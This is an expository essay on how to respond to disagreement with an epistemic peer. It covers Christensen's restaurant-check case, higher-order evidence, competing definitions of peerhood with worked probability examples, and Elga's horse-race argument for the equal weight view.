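# Epistemic Peers and Expert Disagreement on Equal Evidence

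## The basic question: what to think when an equally informed person disagrees

The epistemology of disagreement is the philosophical study of how people should respond when they learn that someone disagrees with them. Some cases are easy. A layperson who disagrees with a virologist about the safety of a vaccine should generally defer, as Croce observes in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*. The hard case is disagreement with an epistemic peer, someone as well placed as you are to judge a particular question correctly. Neither of you can then settle the matter by appealing to better information or better reasoning ability.

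The standard example is splitting a restaurant check. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines having dinner with four others. They can all see the total, and they agree to add a 20 percent tip and split the cost evenly. He and a friend each work out the shares in their heads, and both become highly confident in their answers, but his is $43 per person and hers is $45. The two of them have divided many checks this way. They usually agree, and when they have disagreed, she has been right as often as he has. Neither is unusually tired or alert tonight, neither has had more wine or coffee than the other, and both felt about as sure as usual about their answers.

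Christensen thinks it's clear that he should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45. He adds, a little more cautiously, that he should give the two figures roughly equal credence.

The puzzle is that the friend's answer apparently changes what Christensen should think each diner owes, even though the total on the check, which both of them can read, already determines the correct share. With five diners and a 20 percent tip, the share is $43 if the total is about $179 and $45 if it is $187.50. If Christensen did the sum properly, his answer follows from the total just as surely after his friend speaks as before. Yet it would seem arrogant of him to stay as confident as he was. His only reason to think she made the mistake is that her answer differs from his, and she has the same reason to think he made it.

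The same puzzle arises in cases that require judgment rather than arithmetic. Christensen also describes two meteorologists who studied together, know the same models and have the same data. Applying the models takes some judgment about which past situations resemble the present one. Their past forecasts have been equally accurate, but one now puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 55 percent and the other at 45. Christensen still thinks that each should move toward the other's forecast, even though the data do not determine a single answer.

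A calculator would settle the first dispute, and years of weather records show that the two forecasters are equally accurate. Many expert estimates can't be checked in either way, so experts who disagree must decide how much weight to give each other's views long before anyone learns who was right. For example, researchers who have read largely the same arguments give very different probabilities that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss), and governments and companies have to make decisions in the meantime.

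### Credence and two kinds of evidence

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means complete confidence that the claim is true, 0 means complete confidence that it is false, and 0.5 means being completely undecided. Kelly points out in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the categories of believing, disbelieving and suspending judgment are often too coarse for this subject. A theist and an atheist can meet halfway by becoming agnostics, but an atheist and an agnostic have no halfway attitude to adopt unless they put numbers on their confidence. If the atheist's credence that God exists is 0.1 and the agnostic's is 0.5, the midpoint is 0.3. Numbers also help with groups. Without them, if two theists and one atheist all become agnostics, the atheist's opinion has counted for as much as the other two combined.

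In the restaurant case, splitting the difference means averaging credences, not dollar amounts. Suppose Christensen starts with credence 0.9 that the share is $43, 0.05 that it is $45, and 0.05 that it is something else. His friend has the same credences with the two figures swapped. If they average, each ends up with 0.475 for $43, 0.475 for $45, and 0.05 for all other amounts combined. Neither now thinks the share is $44. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) likewise says that people who split the difference compromise on their confidence in each claim, not on the claims themselves.

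The friend's answer tells Christensen nothing about the bill. The usual explanation of why it still matters starts by separating two kinds of evidence. First-order evidence bears directly on the disputed claim. In the restaurant, it consists of the printed total, the agreed tip and the number of diners. Higher-order evidence concerns whether someone has judged the first-order evidence well. The friend's answer of $45 is higher-order evidence because it suggests that Christensen may have made a mistake. His own answer of $43 is higher-order evidence too, since he is usually good at such calculations. If the friend had told him that he had overlooked a service charge on the back of the check, she would have given him more first-order evidence.

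Christensen ties the distinction to two ways anyone's beliefs can fall short. People have incomplete evidence, and they do not always respond well to the evidence they have. An evening weather report helps with the first problem. A study showing that professors vastly overrate their teaching helps with the second, at least for a professor who thought himself a dynamite teacher. Christensen thinks disagreement with a peer also helps with the second problem, and he regards it as good news because it is an opportunity for improvement.

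Disagreement is only one source of such evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* uses the case of a pilot, Aisha, who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. Pilots at that altitude get this kind of calculation right only half the time. The altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, but it would be reckless of her to head out over the Pacific as confident as before, even if her calculation was correct. A colleague on the ground with the same readings would not have this reason for doubt, because the altitude could impair only Aisha's reasoning.

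The friend's answer gives Christensen reason to doubt his own reasoning, much as the altitude does for Aisha. Such higher-order evidence is odd because someone who takes it seriously seems obliged to set aside other evidence that they still have and that may still be conclusive. In an interview with the magazine 3:16, Christensen called it "a weird, indirect sort of evidence" and said that writers have understood the term in several incompatible ways. He now uses it for evidence that bears on a claim by bearing on the reliability of one's own thinking about that claim.

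### Facts, tastes and decisions

Disagreement with an equally informed person poses a problem only where there is a fact of the matter, or where the parties can reasonably think there is. People who differ over whether chocolate is nicer than vanilla have no error to find in each other. *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Kelly, 2006) gives a historical example where there is a fact to find: whether Harry Truman ordered the atomic bombing of Japan partly to frighten the Soviet Union. He either did or did not, however long qualified historians go on arguing about it. Persistent disagreement sometimes leads people to doubt that there is any fact to be found, as some philosophers have concluded about morality and the logical positivists concluded about theology and metaphysics. Kelly sets this doubt aside to ask what a historian should believe about Truman, given that there is a fact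 to be right about. He also sets aside the psychological question of how people actually respond to disagreement, which is separate from how they should respond. Experiments suggest that people tend to moderate their opinions when they learn that others disagree.

Some disagreements that seem to be about facts are closer to matters of taste. Frances, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes someone who says that we have free will and is untroubled when a friend denies it. She thinks that nobody really knows, and she is only reporting which view she leans toward when she weighs the arguments alone. A peer's disagreement threatens her only if she is stating her overall view, given everything she knows, including what other people think.

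Decisions also differ from beliefs in that a person can believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgment on it, but can only do a thing or not do it. The encyclopedia entry on disagreement gives the example of Laksha, a doctor who must choose between surgery and continued medication for a patient. Her colleagues lean in different directions, and all of them agree that it is a close call. If someone asks her which treatment is best, she can decline to answer, and she probably should. But she cannot avoid choosing a treatment, because waiting for more opinions amounts to choosing medication for the time being.

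For convenience, philosophers often restate a dispute about what to do as a dispute about a claim, such as "surgery is the best option for this patient". Laksha still has to choose, and an even split in credence does not make the options equally good. Christensen and his friend might think $43 and $45 equally likely to be the correct share and still do well to put down $45 each, since overpaying by two dollars is less awkward than leaving the restaurant short. They should base their beliefs on the evidence, but in deciding what to do they should also weigh the consequences of each possible mistake.

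### A reasonable response and a reasonable belief

"What should I think now?" can be a question about how a person changes their beliefs on hearing some news, or about the belief they hold afterwards. The change can be reasonable even when the resulting belief is not. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, Jack hears a bump in the night and concludes that there is an intruder in his house. This is irrational, because he has three cats, two dogs and an old building full of odd noises. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and infers that the intruder must be downstairs. That inference is sensible given what he already believes, but the resulting belief is still irrational because he never had good reason to think there was an intruder.

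The same thing can happen at the dinner table if Christensen reached $43 by misreading the total. When his friend announces $45, he is right to take her seriously and move a long way towards her figure, but his remaining credence in $43 still rests on a misreading. A critic who says he should not give $43 any serious credence is judging his belief, while a defender who says he handled the disagreement well is judging his response to it. In some of their arguments, supporters of the rival accounts are answering different questions.

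### The main answers

Conciliationism is the view that learning of a peer's disagreement requires moving one's credence towards the peer's. The main answers are easiest to compare if we suppose that $43 is correct.

- On the equal weight view, the strongest common form of conciliationism, a peer's verdict counts as much as one's own, so both friends should end up about evenly divided between the two figures.
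- On the steadfast view, a person may rationally keep the same credence after learning that a peer disagrees, so holding on to $43, or to $45, need not be a failure of rationality.
- On the right-reasons view, whoever judged the shared evidence correctly may keep their conclusion, so Christensen may stay at $43 and his friend should come over to it.
- On the total evidence view, the right credence depends on the check and the two opinions together, so Christensen should lose some confidence but may not have to go all the way to an even split.

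These answers differ mostly in how much the original evidence still counts once the opinions are known. On the equal weight view, the opinions of two equally reliable people determine what they should believe, whatever the check supports. On the right-reasons view, the two opinions cancel out, so the friends should believe what the check supports. This view is uncomfortable in practice because the friend who made the mistake feels just as entitled to stand firm as the friend who did not.

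### How the debate arose

The worry is ancient. Sextus Empiricus, who recorded the arguments of the Greek sceptics, listed undecided dispute among the grounds for suspending judgment, and Montaigne returned to it repeatedly in his *Essays*. Kelly turns to the moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick for a modern statement. In the seventh edition of *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) set four conditions for treating an apparently self-evident proposition as certain. Its terms must be clear, it must still seem self-evident after careful reflection, it must be consistent with the other propositions one accepts as self-evident, and other people must not deny it. He included the last condition because truth is the same for all minds, so if two judgments conflict, at least one is wrong. A person with "no more reason to suspect error in the other mind than in my own" is then reduced "temporarily to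 a state of neutrality".

Kelly quotes the passage without the word "temporarily", which makes Sidgwick sound more like a modern conciliationist than he was. Sidgwick went on to describe a mind that alternates between affirming the proposition and being neutral about it, and concluded only that this is very different from scientific certainty. He came closer to the modern view in his essay *Further on the Criteria of Truth and Error*, reprinted in 2000. There he wrote that a philosopher must either "prove independently" that the other person is worse at seeing the truth or accept a loss of confidence. Defenders of the equal weight view now make much the same demand for independent grounds.

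The term "epistemic peer" is more recent. Kelly credits it to Gutting, who used it in 1982 for people alike in intelligence, honesty, thoroughness and similar virtues; Kelly added that peers must be equally familiar with the evidence. Most of the little discussion in those years took place in the philosophy of religion, where philosophers asked whether the variety of other faiths should trouble believers. Peter van Inwagen argued that the problem was one for everyone. In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?* (1996), he asked how he could go on believing that free will is incompatible with determinism when David Lewis, a philosopher he thought formidably able, understood every argument he could produce and rejected the conclusion.

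Sustained work on the general question began in the mid-2000s. Christensen presented his paper at Princeton in the autumn of 2004, and Richard Feldman and Adam Elga published defences of conciliatory views in 2006 and 2007. Kelly opposed such views, arguing at first that a peer's disagreement gives no good reason to change one's original view, so long as one has examined the evidence thoroughly. By 2010 he had replaced this right-reasons position with the total evidence view, on which a peer's opinion carries some weight of its own, though less than on the equal weight view.

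## What makes someone an epistemic peer

Epistemic peers are people who are equally well placed to judge a question. This could mean that they have equal abilities and evidence, or just that they are equally likely to answer correctly. Two people can be peers on one definition but not on another, so the choice of definition affects which disagreements the rival accounts of peer disagreement cover.

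### Equal abilities, equal evidence or equal accuracy

Gutting's definition covers only general intellectual virtues, so two equally careful historians would be peers about Truman's motives even if only one of them had read his diaries. Kelly (2006) rules out such cases by adding the requirement that peers be equally familiar with the evidence. King (2012), in *A Good Peer is Hard to Find*, quotes a stricter definition by Catherine Elgin, on which peers also have the same training and background assumptions. Feldman's definition in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* is looser and requires only that peers be roughly equal in intelligence, reasoning powers, background information and so on.

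General qualities such as intelligence may have little to do with the question in dispute. King imagines a golfer whose caddy has an IQ ten points lower but reads short putts better. If they disagree about whether a five-foot putt will break to the left, the caddy is the better judge. Matheson points out in *Disagreement: Idealized and Everyday* that a physicist may be no more likely than a fifth-grader to know where the nearest Starbucks is.

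Cases like these suggest comparing accuracy directly, as Frances and Matheson do in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They call someone your likelihood peer on a question if you think the two of you are about equally likely to answer it correctly. If you put her chances at 90 percent and your own at 80, you regard her as your likelihood superior, or as your likelihood inferior if the figures are reversed. King thinks the other definitions probably include intelligence and virtue because these usually make people more reliable at reaching the truth.

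Peers need not be good judges, since two people who know nothing about a subject can be peers about it. Matheson doubts that such peers should split the difference when they disagree, because neither is likely to be right. Philosophers writing about peer disagreement therefore nearly always mean competent peers, though they don't always say so.

### Who is right when two people disagree

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) uses a definition similar to equal accuracy, but it covers only cases in which people disagree. You count a friend as a peer about a claim if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. You count her as a superior if you think she would more likely be right, and as an inferior if you think she would more likely be wrong. You make this assessment while setting aside your own reasoning about the claim.

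Elga's definition is about whom you count as a peer, which may differ from who is one. Someone with misleading evidence can reasonably think a wise adviser is a fool, and Elga thinks they should rely on that assessment. He admits that his usage is nonstandard, but argues that it would be odd to call a friend your peer on a question if you think she would more probably be the mistaken one in a disagreement about it, however clever, honest and well informed she is.

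The difference between being right in general and being right in a disagreement is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose two judges answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. On average, the results would be as follows.

| Out of 100 questions | Both judges 90% accurate | First judge 90% accurate, second 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 72 |
| Only the first judge right | 9 | 18 |
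| Only the second judge right | 9 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 2 |

When both judges are 90 percent accurate, they disagree on 18 questions out of 100, and each is right on 9 of them. So when they disagree, each has only a 50 percent chance of being right. Each judge gets 90 questions right, but the other agrees on 81 of them, and a disagreement rules those 81 out. The split is also even for less accurate judges, since two judges who are each right 60 percent of the time would disagree on 48 questions and each would be right on 24.

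If one judge is right 90 percent of the time and another 80 percent, the chance that only the better judge is right is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the chance that only the weaker judge is right is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. They disagree 26 percent of the time, and the better judge is right in 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69 percent, of those cases. The weaker judge is right in nearly a third of the disagreements, so the better judge has good reason to lose some confidence.

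The 69 percent figure assumes that the judges' mistakes are unconnected. Suppose instead that, out of 100 questions, the weaker judge gets wrong all ten that the better judge gets wrong, and ten more. Their accuracies are still 90 and 80 percent, but they now disagree only on the ten extra questions, and the better judge is right about all of them. How much a disagreement should worry you therefore depends on whether the other person tends to make the same mistakes as you, as well as how often they are right.

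### Likelihood peers and conditional peers

Frances and Matheson use two cases to argue that someone can be your likelihood peer without being as likely as you to be right when the two of you disagree. In one, a person is very confident that global warming is happening and thinks that a friend, Taylor, is equally likely to judge the matter correctly. Taylor knows the basic facts about the expert consensus, respects it and has based her opinion on it, but she hasn't yet said what that opinion is. If she turned out to deny that warming is happening, the probability that she was the one in error would be over 95 percent, because her denial would be so surprising that the natural explanation would be that she had made a mistake.

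The other case concerns Janice and Danny, who have taken the same mathematics classes and nearly always get the same grades. In their past disagreements over homework, Janice has been right 40 percent of the time, Danny 40 percent, and neither of them 20 percent. The next time they disagree, if neither has had more time or any other advantage, Danny should think her answer and his own each have a 40 percent chance of being correct. The chances don't add up to 100 percent because, unlike with a yes-or-no question, both of them could be wrong.

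Frances and Matheson describe Janice as Danny's conditional peer. You regard someone as your conditional peer if, after forming your own belief but before hearing theirs, you think the two of you would be equally likely to be right if you disagreed. Taylor is a likelihood peer but, by this test, a conditional inferior.

The arithmetic of the Taylor case is puzzling. If two people are equally likely to be right, the chance that only the first is right equals the chance that only the second is, because the chance that both are right counts equally toward each person's total. Exact likelihood peers are therefore always equally likely to be right when they disagree, provided that both comparisons use the same set of probabilities.

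One way out is to require only that likelihood peers be *about* equally likely to be right. Suppose I think I have a 99.9 percent chance of being right about global warming, Taylor has a 98.1 percent chance, and our mistakes are independent. The gap is less than two percentage points, so we would ordinarily count as equals. But the chance that only I am right is about 1.9 percent, and the chance that only she is right is about 0.1 percent, so I would be right in about 95 percent of our disagreements. On easy questions, where mistakes are rare, a difference in reliability too small to notice can mean that one person is right in nearly every disagreement.

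The other explanation is that the two comparisons use different information. Before looking into the climate evidence, I may have no reason to expect to judge it better than Taylor. Once I am convinced that the planet is warming, I will expect anyone who denies it to be wrong. Frances and Matheson ask about the disagreement after I have formed my belief, so my confidence in warming can affect the answer. Elga asks me to set aside my reasoning about warming. Someone can therefore pass Elga's test and fail theirs. One of the main disputes between conciliatory and steadfast philosophers is whether I may count my own conclusion against her.

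Elga's definition can also exclude people whom Kelly's would include. His example is Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. Ann may think Beth is as thoughtful and well informed as she is. But they have discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these questions. Even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann expects Beth to be wrong about that too, so she does not count Beth as a peer on the question. Because fewer people qualify as peers, Elga can more easily defend giving them equal weight, but the equal weight view would also less often require Ann to give weight to the opinion of someone like Beth.

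### What determines how well placed someone is

Frances and Matheson list eight things that affect how likely someone is to judge a question correctly. Three are about the person: their cognitive ability at the time, their intellectual virtues and any relevant biases. Two are the evidence they use and their background knowledge. The other three are about how they considered the question: how much time they spent on it, how closely they paid attention and what distracted them.

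Two people almost never match on all eight, but they can still be likelihood peers if their advantages offset one another. King gives the example of Scott, who is better at logic, and Tim, who is better at reading instruments. Suppose a question requires them to read an instrument and then draw an inference, and an error at either step gives the wrong answer. If Scott reads the instrument correctly 80 percent of the time and infers correctly 95 percent of the time, he is right in 0.80 × 0.95 = 76 percent of cases. Tim's figures are reversed, so he is also right in 76 percent of cases. If they disagree about the instrument reading alone, they are no longer peers, because Tim reads it correctly 95 percent of the time and Scott only 80 percent.

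A large enough deficit in one respect can cancel almost any advantage in another. Matheson considers a colleague who has much more evidence than you do but is severely drunk, and thinks her disagreement gives you little reason to change your mind. Elga similarly gives less weight to the opinion of a friend who is normally your equal but can't think straight in hot weather. If you were 80 percent confident beforehand that she would be the mistaken one in any hot-day disagreement, you should be 80 percent confident that she is mistaken when one occurs.

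Reading the same material does not make people equally reliable. King imagines that Smith and Jones both read the *National Enquirer* and *The New York Times*, but Smith trusts the *Enquirer* and Jones trusts the *Times*. If the *Times* is more accurate, Jones will form true beliefs more often than Smith, even though they have the same information. Each person's background belief about which sources to trust affects how he interprets everything else.

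### Whether two people ever have the same evidence

Feldman uses a pair he calls Early and Late to explain why shared evidence matters. Both see a forecast of rain on the six o'clock news. Early goes to bed, and Late stays up for a revised forecast of no rain. They wake up with different beliefs about the day's weather, and each belief is reasonable, so their disagreement isn't puzzling. It would be puzzling only if Late told Early about the revised forecast and they still disagreed.

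Some evidence may be impossible to share. Van Inwagen, troubled by David Lewis's disagreement with him about free will, considered whether he might have some incommunicable insight that Lewis lacked. He could repeat every argument and describe how compelling a premise seemed to him, but he could not give Lewis the experience of finding it compelling. If he had such an insight and it counts as evidence, the two never had the same evidence, however long they talked. Lewis's disagreement would then not show that van Inwagen had misjudged his own evidence.

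Feldman replies that both sides have private evidence. He imagines two people at a window overlooking a college quad, who have equally good eyesight and know each other to be honest. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle of the quad, where he often is, and the other sees nobody there. Neither can share their visual experience, so their evidence differs. Yet Feldman thinks that once they have told each other what they see, both should suspend judgment about whether the dean is there, because something has gone wrong with one person's vision and neither has reason to think it is the other's.

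Feldman sums up the principle behind the example as "evidence of evidence is evidence". If I learn that you have good evidence for a claim, I gain some evidence for it, even if I never see yours. So van Inwagen can't treat his own insight as the only one that matters once he knows that Lewis has an insight pointing the other way. He needs some reason, other than its being his own, to think that his insight is the accurate one.

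Some philosophers think it matters whose experience or opinion is being considered. According to Frances and Matheson, Michael Huemer holds that an experience is stronger evidence for the person who has it than for anyone else. Matheson allows a smaller advantage. People know their own opinions by introspection but have to take other people's word for theirs, so they usually have better grounds for thinking that they hold their own opinion than for thinking that someone else holds a different one. That gives them a slight reason to favour their own view, though other differences between the two people may outweigh it.

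Feldman seems right that private evidence alone does not entitle someone to stand firm. But the quad case is so clear because the two people know that their eyesight is equally good. Philosophers have no equivalent of an eye test for insights about free will, so van Inwagen and Lewis can't establish that theirs are equally reliable.

Peers' evidence may only need to be equally good, not identical. Matheson holds that the people at the window have different evidence that supports their respective conclusions equally well. He also borrows an example from Christensen in which two people each run a poll on an issue, using equally large and equally representative samples. They know their data differ, but neither has grounds for thinking their own poll is better.

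### The objection that peers hardly exist

King argues that disagreements with known peers are rare, at least on the complex questions that draw philosophers to the subject. In such a disagreement, the two people must really disagree and not just use a word differently, have the same relevant evidence, and be equally disposed to respond to it well. They must also have good reason to think that all of this is true.

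The evidence requirement is hard to meet even if only arguments, not private insights, count as evidence. King describes two experienced metaphysicians, Mike and Keith, who have similar training, publish on the same problem and have discussed it at conferences and by letter. They know most of the same arguments but not all of them, so strictly speaking their evidence differs. To find a pair who meet the requirement, King has to invent Peter and David, who do what few real people do: they read the same books and articles, attend the same conferences and keep matching logs of the hours they spend thinking about free will. If intuitions also count as evidence, Peter and David don't meet the requirement either, because each finds a different view of freedom intuitive.

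King accepts that novices on the first day of a chemistry course might be peers, because they have so little evidence to share, and that people could be peers about the rules of tic-tac-toe. Matheson is more skeptical and says that exact peers don't exist.

Feldman relaxes the definition to require only rough equality, but King answers that a small difference in evidence can matter a great deal. Two detectives, Holmes and Mason, share all the evidence in a murder case except the clue that establishes the defendant's guilt, which only Holmes has. They are roughly equal by any ordinary standard, but Holmes can rationally keep his belief when Mason disagrees. Lougheed (2019) states the resulting dilemma. If peers can differ even slightly, the difference might explain why they disagree, but if they can't differ at all, there are hardly any peers.

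Lougheed considers a suggestion from Elgin's later work that two scientists can have the same reasoning abilities but different reasoning styles, which would allow peers to disagree without either being the worse reasoner. He objects that a difference in style could explain a disagreement away just as a difference in evidence could. That should depend on whether we know which person has the advantage, as we do with the detectives in Holmes's case. If two scientists reason differently and nobody knows which style works better on their problem, the difference may explain why they disagree, but it gives neither of them a reason to prefer their own answer.

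That is also why the rarity of exact peers matters less than it seems to. Frances and Matheson compare peerhood with weight. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but you often can't tell by looking which of them is heavier. If you had to decide which of them should cross a weak bridge first, you would be no better off than if their weights were identical. Similarly, if you disagree with a neighbour about whether property taxes will go up next year, you may know that you think faster than she does but not how closely she follows local politics. You then have no reason to rank either of you above the other, even though you also have no reason to think you are exactly equal.

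One difference between knowing that you and someone else are equally good judges and not knowing who is better is how much a settled dispute should change your view of the other person. If you and a colleague have each been right in 50 of your last 100 disagreements, one more settled in your favour should hardly change your view of her. If you don't know how your judgment compares with your neighbour's, a single settled dispute about taxes could reasonably change your view a good deal. Until the dispute is settled, though, the disagreement gives you much the same reason to doubt yourself in either case.

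Even a person who knows they are better placed than someone who disagrees with them still has some reason to become less confident. Matheson compares two reliable thermometers in the same room, one slightly more reliable than the other. The better one reads 80 degrees and the other reads 74. It would be a mistake to stay as confident of 80 as before just because that reading came from the better instrument. On Matheson's view, a person should revise their confidence less than they would in a disagreement with an exact peer if they have reason to think themselves better placed, and more if they have reason to think themselves worse placed.

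King thinks exact peers are rare, but that disagreement is still a problem. He suggests that the real problem is what people don't know about each other. He finds it plausible that people are not rational in holding a belief if they know someone else rejects it and they have no reason to think themselves more likely to be right. Far more people are in that position than have ever met an exact peer. King leaves open what could count as such a reason, and whether it must be independent of the question in dispute.

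## The argument for giving a peer's view equal weight

Defenders of the equal weight view think that any reason you have for trusting yourself over a peer must be independent of the question you disagree about. Frances and Matheson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat this as one of three claims that make up the view:

- Defeat: learning that a peer disagrees with you gives you a reason to believe that you are mistaken.
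- Equal Weight: that reason is just as strong as the reason your own opinion gives you to believe that you are right.
- Independence: your reasons for discounting the peer's opinion must be independent of the disagreement itself.

Independence is the most disputed of the three. Without it, someone could accept the other two and still dismiss every peer who disagreed, by arguing that anyone who gets such an easy sum wrong can't be a peer after all.

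The case for Defeat starts from ordinary testimony. If you hadn't looked at the restaurant check, a reliable friend's word that each share was $45 would give you a good reason to believe it. Frances and Matheson think it gives you that reason whether or not you have already formed a view, and a reason to believe $45 is also a reason to think that your own answer of $43 is wrong. For Equal Weight, they argue that we give more weight to the word of people who are better placed to know, so we should give the same weight to people who are equally well placed. The case for Independence is that you could reasonably discount your friend's answer because she had drunk too much or because only you had double-checked, but it would be odd to discount it because the share is $43, since that is what she denies.

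Thermometers illustrate all three claims. Suppose we know that your thermometer and mine are equally reliable, and in the same room mine reads 72 degrees and yours reads 75. Your reading gives me as strong a reason to doubt that it is 72 degrees as mine gives me to believe it. I can't dismiss your thermometer as faulty just because it disagrees with mine. I would need other evidence, such as having seen you drop it. I also have no reason to trust mine more just because I am the one holding it.

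But a thermometer is not part of the person who reads it, and Richard Foley argued that it is misleading to think of someone in a dispute as a neutral arbiter between two parties. Christensen replies by returning to his two equally accurate meteorologists. Suppose that before making their forecasts, they ask which of them would more likely be wrong if one arrived at 55 percent and the other at 45. Each should answer that they would be equally likely to be wrong. Once the forecasts are in, each finds their own reasoning convincing, but both knew beforehand that they would, so neither has learned anything that should change the answer.

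### The horse race

Elga argues for the equal weight view by asking what would happen if you regularly favoured your own side. Suppose you watch a two-horse race with a friend whom you regard as a peer at judging such races. You become confident that Horse A won, and she becomes equally confident that Horse B did. If you could reasonably be 70 percent confident that you were right, you would have evidence that you judged this race correctly and she didn't, and therefore some evidence that you are the better judge. Elga thinks this is absurd, and more obviously so over a long series of races whose results you never learn.

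With 50 disagreements, you would expect to have been right in 35. If you treat the races as unconnected, you should be about 99.8 percent confident that you were right in more than half. You and your friend have the same score on the races you agreed about, so you should be just as confident that your overall record is better than hers. You would have reached this conclusion without learning the result of a single race. The argument has four steps:

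1. At the start, you think that you and your friend are equally likely to be right if you disagree.
2. In each disagreement, you may be 70 percent confident that you are right.
3. If so, you may add up these judgments and conclude that you have the better record and are probably the better judge.
4. Comparing your verdicts with hers, without learning any results, gives you no evidence that you are the better judge.

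The first three steps contradict the fourth, and Elga rejects the second. A critic who wants to keep the second can't reject the first, which only says that the friend counts as a peer. If you had expected all along to be right in 70 percent of your disagreements, you would never have regarded her as a peer. Rejecting the third step doesn't help much. The figure of 99.8 percent depends on the races being unconnected, but you would expect to be right in 35 disagreements out of 50 however they were connected. So the critic has to reject the fourth step and say that a person can sometimes discover that they are the better judge just by comparing verdicts.

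A defender of the right-reasons view might say this only about people who actually judged the races better. Elga thinks that comparing verdicts gives even these people no evidence that they judged better. He calls this kind of reasoning bootstrapping, a term from an older objection to the theory that people can gain knowledge from a reliable method without knowing that it is reliable. On that theory, you could look at a series of red walls, note each time that the wall is red and that it looks red to you, and conclude that your colour vision is excellent, even though your only evidence of each wall's colour was how it looked to you.

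Kelly rejects the fourth step outright. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, retells Kelly's example as a graduate seminar in meteorology. Another student, whom you hardly know, has made a few sensible comments. He disagrees with you about something you were confident of, and you become less confident. But he then disagrees with you about two dozen other, largely unrelated questions. It now seems reasonable to conclude he is a poor judge of meteorology and to return to your original opinion on the first question, although nobody has told you any of the answers.

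Christensen agrees, and thinks that conciliationists can too. He compares the students to almanacs. Suppose you have good reason to believe that your almanac is 98 percent accurate. So are 99 percent of all almanacs, but the other 1 percent are right only 1 percent of the time. You look up a yes-or-no question, and a stranger's almanac gives the opposite answer. If the almanacs' mistakes are independent, the chance that yours is right falls from 98 percent to about 60 percent. If the two then disagree on a second question, the chance that yours was right about the first rises to about 93 percent, and after 17 disagreements in a row it is above 99.9 percent. Two good almanacs would almost never disagree so often, so one is almost certainly very bad, and you already had reason to think it wasn't yours.

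The seminar works the same way if you began surer of your own basic competence than of a stranger's. You have no such advantage in the horse race. If you were equally sure of your friend's competence and your own, a long run of disagreements would suggest that something was badly wrong with one of you, but not which one. Kelly's example therefore shows that the fourth step needs an exception for people who started with an advantage. It doesn't show that you may be 70 percent confident of being right in a disagreement with someone you consider your equal in every relevant way.

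### Elga's refined rule

So far the view covers only peers and ignores anything you learn during the disagreement. Elga therefore replaces it with a more general rule, on which your credence that you are right should equal your prior credence that you would be right, conditional on the circumstances of the disagreement. On a hot day, for example, the rule gives less weight to a friend who can't think straight in the heat. The name "equal weight" is a little misleading, since the rule requires your response to match the trust you had in the other person beforehand, and this often means giving people unequal weight. *Conciliation and Peer-Demotion in the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2012) uses this requirement to separate the two camps, describing non-conciliatory views as those on which your response may depart from that prior trust.

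Elga's prior credence is the one you have when you set aside your own reasoning about the disputed question and whatever you know of your friend's. You need not have held it at an earlier time, since you may have thought the question through years before you met her. Elga compares this to asking how far you trust the singer Jennifer Lopez, leaving aside what you have read about her in the tabloids. You can answer without remembering a time before you read them, as long as you can separate their influence from everything else you know about her.

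The circumstances can include how much scratch paper each person had, how much coffee they had drunk and how confident they felt. They can even include that a multiplication problem involved carrying a lot of 1s, if you know that your friend tends to forget them. But they can't include your calculation line by line, because you would have to go through it again to judge how likely you were to be right, and your answer would then depend on the reasoning you were supposed to set aside. The rule would also become trivial, because it would only tell you to take all of your evidence into account, which nobody disputes. Elga therefore wants the description to be just coarse enough that you can judge how likely you are to be right without redoing the disputed reasoning.

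Elga tests his rule on a modest dinner bill. You work out that your share is $28, and your friend says $280. It seems clear that you should trust your own answer more, even though you regard her as a peer at arithmetic. Elga says his rule gives the same result, because you have learned that her answer strikes you as absurd, and you would have expected to be right in a disagreement like that.

Some invented figures show how this can be consistent with her being a peer. Suppose the two of you have disagreed 200 times, and each of you was right 100 times. In 40 of those disagreements you found her answer absurd, and you were right in 34 of the 40. If all you know is that you find her answer absurd this time, you should be 85 percent confident that you are right. Suppose she then says that she finds your answer just as absurd. If that also happened in 10 of the 40 cases, and you were right in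 5 of those 10, your confidence should fall to 50 percent.

Elga accepts this result for friends with such a history. Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, defends equal weight but finds the result deeply implausible when the friend's answer is plainly false. He argues that in such cases you "just see" that the answer is wrong, as you see that 2 + 2 = 4, rather than relying on a report from your faculties as you would on a thermometer reading. Your friend then either lacks evidence that you have, doesn't really disagree, or has some cognitive malfunction, so she is not a peer on this occasion.

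An example from Christensen makes this hard to rely on. Two people with savant syndrome can tell whether an eight-digit number is prime without conscious calculation. They are equally accurate, and each very occasionally gets one wrong. One of them "sees" that a number is prime, and the other "sees" that it isn't. Neither can settle the disagreement by how obvious the answer seems. Bogardus could reply that at least one of them only seems to see the answer. But if they can't tell which, his distinction doesn't help them decide whom to believe.

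### Why your own reasoning has to be set aside

The rule and the claim that a friend's different answer is no reason to stop counting her as a peer both depend on Independence, Christensen's principle that you must evaluate another person's opinion without relying on the reasoning behind your own. Christensen argues that without this principle, someone who believes a claim could reason that the claim is true, that anyone who denies it is therefore wrong, and that there is no need to worry about their disagreement, however reliable they generally are. A layperson could dismiss any number of experts in this way.

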